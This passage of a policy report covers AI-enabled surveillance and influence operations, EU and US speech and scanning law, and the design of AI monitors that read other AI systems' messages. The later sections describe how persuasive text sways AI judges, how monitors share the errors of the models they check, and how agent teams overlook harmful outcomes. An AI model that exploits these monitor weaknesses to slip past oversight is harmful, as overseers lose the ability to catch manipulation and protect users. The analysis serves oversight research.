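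The largest system, in Mali, monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build it. The platform can recognise a speaker's voice on different phone numbers, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the platform because it runs on local models.

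Some operators work on both surveillance and fake accounts. OpenAI reports that the Chinese users who called their fake accounts a "water army" also asked ChatGPT to assess the public-opinion risks of protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai. They wanted a design for a system to collect and store "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The commercial vendor in the table also had more than 255 fake accounts in preparation. Anthropic thinks the vendor might have used them to gain the trust of the people it was profiling.

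### How much new power monitoring creates

People who want more monitoring can argue that covert campaigns are themselves an attack on free expression. Large numbers of fake accounts posing as neighbours can convince people that their views are unpopular, which makes them less willing to voice those views. Campaigns also target speakers directly. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report tried to generate abuse aimed at the dissident Li Ying, and Anthropic disrupted an operation that had planned mass complaints and bot attacks against Uyghur journalists. On this view, removing fake accounts protects real speakers without silencing anyone, because the accounts' supposed owners don't exist.

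The opposing argument is that software able to detect hidden coordination can detect it whatever its purpose. Protest organisers in a repressive country may use false names, keep backup accounts and agree in private on when to post, just as covert operators do. The two groups differ in who they are and why they are doing it, which the people reading the software's output have to judge. Even if those people are trustworthy now, the next government may replace them with people who are not.

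Both arguments are sound, but the second is much stronger for private data than for public posts. The Iranian unit could analyse 155,216 tweets with a commercial AI model, so a rule that stopped platforms from analysing public posts would have done little to protect the 39 accounts the unit named. But outsiders usually can't get login records and private messages without the company's help, so a system that searches all of them for signs of manipulation would give a government something it could not easily build for itself.

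### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what users store or send, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity, though services may still search voluntarily.

Articles 34 and 35 push platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in the other direction. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose, including those to elections and civic debate, and to consider how fake or automated use contributes. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

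A large platform probably could not assess fake use without software that analyses behaviour across the whole service. The articles are formally compatible, since a company can choose its own methods and nobody orders it to check every post. In practice, a company may remove more than it should if it fears a fine for doing too little. To prevent this, the law also requires companies to assess risks to rights including free expression and privacy, and Article 35 requires them to consider how their measures affect those rights.

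In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The European Commission then opened an investigation into whether TikTok had met its duties on election risks. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced the money behind one of the suspicious hashtag campaigns to a rival party, whose own campaign had apparently helped Georgescu. The annulment protected voters if a covert campaign swung the result, but if investigators misread the evidence, their mistake helped to cancel more than nine million votes.

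### Scanning private messages in the EU

The duties in Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to ordinary private messaging, although public channels on a messaging app can count as a platform. The EU is debating whether to have private messages scanned in negotiations over a separate law on child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control". Nobody in those negotiations is proposing to scan for political manipulation, but the result will affect whether companies build systems that could.

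A temporary regulation already allows companies to scan messages voluntarily if the messages are not end-to-end encrypted, meaning the company can read them. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as doing this. The regulation expires on 3 April 2028.

The EU's institutions disagree about what should replace it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a leaked German cable, according to which at least nine member states want to allow companies to search for known abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, and to require approval in advance. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without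 agreement on scanning.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. A document leaked on 1 December indicates that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side, has since proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks messages before encrypting them. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating session is on 8 December.

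Published data on error rates are still poor. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, according to Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. Germany's federal police said that 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 through the American clearing house for such material did not involve a crime under German law. This figure doesn't measure software error, since some of the reports may have come from people and some of the material may be illegal elsewhere. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan must publish their error rates and their numbers of hits and false positives, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026).

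Scanning for manipulation would almost certainly be less accurate than scanning for known abuse images. Software can compare a photo with a database of confirmed abuse images, but there is no equivalent database of manipulative messages, and people often disagree about which messages are manipulative. If people sent a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 100,000 innocent messages a day would go to a reviewer. Most manipulation is also legal, whereas possessing abuse images is a crime.

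### United States law

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech and leaves private companies largely free to moderate. Officials can't ban a post merely because it is false or because it is foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad, ruling that the requirement burdened their right to receive it.

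Officials can still tell a platform what they have found, but people disagree about when this becomes pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, partly because they could not trace particular removals to the government rather than to the platforms' own policies. It didn't decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

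Automated moderation could make such cases even harder to bring. If an agency sends a platform a list of suspicious accounts and the platform trains a detector on it, someone whose post disappears a year later has little chance of showing that the agency was responsible.

In 2025 the Trump administration ended much of the federal government's work against foreign influence. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the State Department shut its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had helped censor Americans. Critics replied that the closures would leave platforms without warnings based on intelligence that only governments have.

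The same administration began using AI to look for disfavoured opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting an AI-assisted review of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, to find people who appeared to support Hamas. Such software can confuse supporting Palestinians with supporting Hamas, and a person it flags could lose their visa. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizen academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech, but the judge did not rule on the software.

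### Designs that lower the cost

Judging coordination and provenance instead of content, as Schroeder and colleagues recommend, reduces the risk of open political bias. It does little to protect privacy, because studying behaviour requires records of what everyone does and when. It also does not remove the risk to organised activists. Behaviour can also be hard to separate from opinion. Hamilton 68 selected accounts by what they engaged with, and sharing a link usually expresses an opinion.

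Scoring posts on the user's device protects privacy only if the result stays there. A false alarm then results in little more than a misleading label. If the program reports matches to a company or the police, it becomes a search of the device. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Users would also have to trust whoever updates the program, since an update could change what it looks for.

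Reports that contain only totals, like those from Anthropic's tool Clio, don't identify individuals, but people can still draw false conclusions about a group from them. Hamilton 68 published only totals for the accounts on its list, which protected the people behind them but also kept outsiders from finding mistakes in the list. One compromise is to let independent auditors, bound by confidentiality, check a random sample of the accounts behind each total.

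Audits can show whether errors fall more heavily on some communities, but they need far more accounts when error rates are low. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts in one community and 2% in another. Testing it on 2,500 known innocent accounts from each would give about 25 and 50 false alarms, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce. If the rates were 0.002% and 0.004%, low enough for use on a whole platform, an equally clear result would take 1.25 million such accounts from each.

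Reviewing only flagged accounts takes less work than reviewing all accounts. But an auditor who compared only precision, the share of flags that are correct, could miss a large difference in how many people are wrongly flagged. For example, two communities might have a million members each, with 2,000 members flagged in one and 1,000 in the other. If reviewers find that 90% of the flags in each community are wrong, precision is 10% in both, but the first has 1,800 wrongly flagged members and the second has 900.

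These audits also intrude on privacy, because someone must first sort people by politics, religion or language. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. This requirement is useful, but it leaves out Arabic, Russian and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak.

Notice and appeal help people after a mistake. Under the same law, platforms must generally explain a removal, a suspension or a reduction in a post's reach, and say whether they used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Appeals shorten wrongful penalties, but they can't make up for being silenced in the week before an election. Someone who writes under a pseudonym may also give up an appeal that requires identity documents. People running real manipulation campaigns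 receive the same notices, which can help them work out how they were detected. The law gives no right to notice or appeal to someone on a private investigator's list, and people on an intelligence agency's list will rarely learn they are on it.

### What is left for encrypted conversations

A messaging company can find some abuse without reading messages. WhatsApp reported in 2019 that it banned over 2 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three-quarters of them without a recent user complaint. Its software relied on signals such as how an account had registered and how fast it sent messages. In 2020 WhatsApp limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat per forward, and said that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. The limit applies to every viral message, so nobody has to judge the content, but it slows true warnings as much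 as propaganda.

Both methods protect what people say, but they give less protection to records of whom people talk to and when, which can be just as revealing. The Malian platform inferred secret meetings and flagged people who used encryption, neither of which requires reading a message. A company that deletes such records sooner has less to hand over, but also less evidence when it investigates a slow campaign.

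Recipients can also choose to forward messages for checking. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) studied a WhatsApp tipline to which Indian users sent content for fact-checking during the 2019 election. The tips covered the most popular content in large public groups well, and most of it reached the tipline before it appeared in those groups. A tipline exposes only the messages that recipients choose to share, but the senders have not agreed to this, and hostile users can flood the tipline with false reports.

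The European Parliament wants judge-approved searches for abuse material. Investigators could use the same kind of search against a suspected influence operation if the law made its conduct a crime. The searches would leave out nearly everyone else's messages. But investigators would need a suspect first, so these searches could extend a case that began with public accounts or payment records and would rarely reveal a new one.

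Manipulation in a one-to-one encrypted chat is the hardest to detect. The sender may write to only a few people at a normal pace, which leaves no unusual traffic for the messaging company to notice. Unless the target becomes suspicious and reports the chat, only software on one of the two devices could detect the manipulation.

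## AI monitors that read AI communications

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the communications of other AI systems and flags problems. People can check only a tiny share of what chatbots and AI agents now write. Whether AI monitors could check the rest depends partly on whose messages they read and who acts on their warnings.

### From input to action

A company monitor reads what an AI company's own models say to people. It receives each conversation and, ideally, the system prompt, which may contain a sales goal hidden from the user. A small model scores the conversations against a written definition of manipulation, and a stronger model rereads any that score above a threshold. The company can then block a reply, cut off the business customer whose instructions caused the manipulation, or change how it trains the model. Anthropic used the same two-stage design in its study of Claude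 conversations, but only to count risky conversations after they had taken place.

Staff who act on a monitor's report need it to describe the conversation accurately. Kath and colleagues cite research in which language models cleaned up toxic wording when explaining it, and so left out important cues.

A personal screener reads posts, emails or chatbot replies on behalf of the person receiving them. As messages arrive, it labels them, moves them down the feed or shows a warning, and the user decides what to do. Schroeder and colleagues propose that social media platforms offer screeners called "AI shields". Users would then rely on companies that profit from fake engagement to supply the tool that hides it. A screener from an independent company would avoid that conflict, but it would need the platform's cooperation to access anything beyond what appears on the user's screen.

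The closest existing product is scam detection on phones. Google began testing a version on its Pixel phones in late 2024. A model on the phone analyses a call and warns the user if it detects a pattern typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urging an immediate transfer. This shows that a phone can screen a live conversation without sending it elsewhere. It is weak evidence that a phone could recognise political manipulation, because bank fraud follows a small number of scripts and usually ends in a request for money. Even judging how well the system detects scams would require independent figures for missed scams and false alarms.

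Companies increasingly split large jobs among several AI agents, which message each other about the work and edit shared files. An agent-team monitor reads the messages, the files and a log of each agent's actions. It looks for an agent that is persuading the others to do something harmful, or for a problem that all of them are ignoring. It can then pause the team, alert a person or undo a change.

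### What each monitor can read

A company's monitor can cover everything on its own service, but not what people run elsewhere on open-weight models. A personal screener can check messages from any model because it reads whatever reaches the user, but it covers only the part of a campaign aimed at that person. An agent-team monitor can record every message if one organisation runs all the agents. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each side can log the exchange but not the other agent's instructions. Companies don't always monitor everything they have access to. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in a leading AI company's monitoring of its own agents, and the company then widened its coverage.

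Reading every message may still not be enough. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which one or two AI agents tried to change the views of up to 41 others on a policy question. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every agent a multiple-choice question about the policy and calculated its stance from the probability it gave each answer. With one persuader and GPT-4o as the model, 53% of the other agents moved noticeably towards the persuader's position and ended up supporting it.

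The agents rarely mentioned their changes of view. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and another 12.4% expressed a softer one, so someone who read the messages would have missed most of the change. The paper recommends also recording which agent saw which content and regularly asking the agents for their views. This is practical for a company's own agents, but nobody can question every user of a social network after each post. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and an agent's answer to a survey question may not predict what it does.

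Persuading an AI agent can also change how it does unrelated work. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with AI agents about controversial topics, then gave them unrelated tasks. Agents doing web research took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16% more websites. Such changes would appear in an agent's activity log but not necessarily in its final report. Agents that changed their stated views more readily did not show larger changes in behavior, so asking agents for their opinions would not reliably reveal these changes either. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that newer ones outperform.

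### Skill relative to the persuader

Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues did well on clear examples but poorly on hard ones. A monitor at that level could count crude guilt trips, but it would be little use against a chatbot that persuades with a stream of relevant facts. To save money, a company that wants to read every conversation will usually choose a monitor smaller than the model it is monitoring, which makes subtle persuasion even harder to detect.

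Applying written criteria is hard for AI judges even when the subject isn't manipulation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models and a cheap classifier called Jev rate chatbot replies that people had already rated. A program that ignored the replies and always predicted the same ratings matched people's ratings 60% of the time. The language models matched 39% to 55%, and Jev matched at most 49%. Another classifier reached 63%, but its training data included ratings from the same collection. These low figures partly reflect differences in how people and models use the rating scale.

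Models are much better at recognising which side a post is on. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5 mini identified the stance of Reddit posts with 96% accuracy. The researchers argue that checking single messages will fail as AI writing becomes indistinguishable from people's, and that monitors should look for signals such as unusual shifts in a whole group's opinion.

Their own simulations suggest how difficult that would be. The same 80 AI agents raised opposition to capitalism among 200 simulated users by 33 percentage points, but opposition to feminism by half a point, so a monitor couldn't look for a shift of any standard size. Real opinion also moves with the news. The monitor would also have to work quickly. When the researchers removed the agents after 10 of the 50 rounds, opinion soon went most of the way back, but when they removed them after 30, it ended up about where it would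 have been if the agents had stayed.

### Whether persuasive text sways the monitor

A monitor must read a persuasive message to judge it, and may be persuaded by it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 AI judges that graded maths solutions from 0 to 5. Every solution contained a mistake. The researchers added sentences that had no bearing on the maths, such as a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. That appeal to consistency had the strongest effect, raising GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to pity usually failed. Larger models were not much harder to persuade, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion only partly worked.

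An increase of 0.31 points is modest. It is arguably more worrying that many judges gave faulty solutions more than 3.5 out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade them, although some solutions may have deserved partial credit.

Newer models can be swayed without special rhetoric. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation that supported the answer.

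| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42% | 23% |
| Plain explanation | 30% | 13% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 29% | 12% |
| Explanation using persuasion techniques | 30% | 13% |

On average, the persuasion techniques did not make a plain explanation more persuasive, so removing emotional language from a message before the monitor reads it would be unlikely to help. The explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers, so on average the judges became more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

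If every message came with an explanation, the monitor's operator could compensate with a stricter standard. But only some messages will have explanations, so a stricter standard would also catch more of the innocent messages that lack them.

The smallest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, is closest to what a personal screener on a phone might use. It rejected 67% of wrong answers without an explanation but only 27% with a plain one. Without explanations, it also rejected 61% of correct answers, so it barely distinguished them from wrong ones to begin with. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. However, explanations swayed GPT-5.6 Luna on a second set of images, so it is hard to say that newer models have solved the problem.

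These experiments test whether judges accept wrong answers, whereas a monitor looks for manipulation. Its instructions tell it to treat pressure and one-sided argument as warning signs, so persuasive writing might make it more suspicious. This needs testing, because a message that gives good reasons for itself may look like honest advice. The results of Jeong and colleagues suggest starting the monitor afresh for each conversation, as a simple precaution, so that an argument in one can't affect how it judges the next.

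### Whether the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor is most useful when it detects the monitored model's errors. Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim in 10% of its conversations, and the monitor misses 10% of false claims. If these failures were independent, a false claim would get past the monitor in 1% of conversations. If the monitor accepted half of the chatbot's false claims as true, the figure would be 5%.

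Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

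Buying the monitor from another company provides less independence than one might expect. After adjusting for accuracy and other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. As AI improves, monitors could therefore become more capable but less independent.

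This affects the common design in which a cheap classifier reads everything and a stronger model rechecks some of it. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 ratings that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The three language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight.

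Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 cases that several people had rated, the raters disagreed with each other on 62. People disagree at least as much about manipulation, so two models that agree may only share a convention that many users would reject. Evidence that doesn't come from reading text, such as payment records or measured changes in belief, is a better check on a monitor than a second language model.

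### Safety in teams of agents

Another approach is to have agents monitor each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

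The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a model's general ability did not predict how safely it would work in a team.

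Mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis job with the two most capable models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. It added about 26 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, though the benefit varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety document and added about 32 points.

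Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis case to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Once the researchers accounted for this behaviour, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

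These agents were cooperating, and nobody had told them to manipulate each other, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about persuasion. It suggests that a monitor for a team of agents needs clear responsibility for the result and the power to change it. An experiment on consulting proposals came closer to testing an outside monitor, because its ethics lead was outside the normal chain of command. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with such a lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. An AI judge gave the scores, and all the agents ran on Claude models.

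The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a kind of monitor. It read the transcripts of the software jobs and recorded whether any agent had noticed a harmful outcome. It had been given the outcome of each run before it started reading, which a monitor watching a team at work would not have.

### What it would cost

Suppose a service carries one billion messages a day, averaging 200 tokens (about 150 words) each, for a total of 200 billion tokens. In October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs listed the small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At the reading price, either model could read every message for $20,000 a day.

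If a first model reads 200 billion tokens a day and flags 1% of them, a stronger model has 2 billion to reread. Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 per million tokens read, so rereading them costs $8,000. Adding the $20,000 for the first pass brings the total to $28,000 a day, or about $10 million a year.

A working system would cost more, because the models also have to read instructions and write an answer. The next table assumes 300 tokens of instructions with every message.

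| Step | Tokens a day | Price per million | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model reads all messages | 200 billion | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Small model reads the instructions each time | 300 billion | $0.10 | $30,000 |
| Small model writes a 5-token verdict | 5 billion | $0.50 | $2,500 |
| Stronger model reads flagged messages and instructions | 5 billion | $4 | $20,000 |
| Stronger model writes 200 tokens on each | 2 billion | $20 | $40,000 |
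| Total | 512 billion | | $112,500 |

That is about $41 million a year, or one cent for every 89 messages. *LLM API Pricing 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and using it as the stronger model would bring the total to about $74 million. Having Astra read everything would cost $5 million a day, not counting its output.

A classifier could make the first step even cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.02 to $0.042 per million tokens for the two classifiers they tested, with no charge for output. At those prices, the cost in the first three rows of the table would fall from $52,500 to between $10,000 and $21,000.

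If the small model reread the previous ten messages each time for context, it would process another 2 trillion tokens a day, at an extra cost of $200,000 a day. Reading each conversation once, after it ends, avoids this expense, but then the monitor can't interrupt the conversation. Discounts for repeated text would lower the cost, and an AI company running its own models would pay less than list price.

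Human reviewers would probably cost more than the models. If the stronger model confirmed 1% of the 10 million flagged messages, reviewers would have 100,000 a day to check. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, this would cost about $417,000 a day, nearly four times the computing bill in the table. A company could check only a sample, but then the AI monitor would decide most cases without human review.

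### Privacy and control over speech

Supporters of AI monitoring can point out that a model checks every message equally closely, whereas people get tired and can read only samples. A model can also read a conversation that lasted for weeks, which matters when no single reply looks alarming. A company can run a monitor without collecting new data because it already holds the conversations, and tools such as Clio can hide individual conversations from staff. A personal screener that keeps its results on the device reveals even less.

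The strongest objection is that whoever controls the monitor's instructions, a few sentences of text, would control how it treats a billion messages a day. They could change "flag manipulation" to "flag divisive content" and affect every message at once, without having to convince thousands of human moderators. Personal screeners spread this power more widely if people can choose between several, but much less if every phone comes with the same one switched on.

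The risk grows if the system can also reply. Schroeder and colleagues consider having defensive AI agents post openly labelled messages against a detected campaign. They call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would accept it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and clear watermarks on everything the agents post.

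### Which conditions are met today

| Condition | Company monitor | Personal screener | Agent-team monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the messages | Yes, on the company's own service | Yes, for what reaches the user | Yes, if one organisation runs every agent |
| Enough skill | For obvious tactics | For some obvious tactics | Little tested on manipulation |
| Resistance to persuasion | Doubtful | Doubtful, especially for small models | Doubtful |
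| Independent errors | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, especially if all agents use one model |
| Acceptable cost and privacy | Mostly | Yes, if results stay on the device | Mostly, if the work involves little personal data |

No version meets all five conditions. The company monitor comes closest, if it is used to find obvious manipulation by the company's own chatbots and measure whether such manipulation is becoming more common. Some errors are tolerable for this use because the company can recheck a sample by hand and correct its estimate. Blocking replies automatically, or certifying that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people, would require much better evidence on hard cases.

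A personal screener can be less accurate and still be useful, because a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban. The browser warnings described earlier made people less likely to follow manipulative recommendations, though more than half still followed them. A screener that often warned about honest messages might still lose its users' trust.

Monitors of agent teams have the best access but the least evidence behind them. A company can log everything its agents do, question them about their views and stop them without silencing any person. There is still no test of whether a monitor with the authority of Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead would notice in time if one agent tried to manipulate the others.
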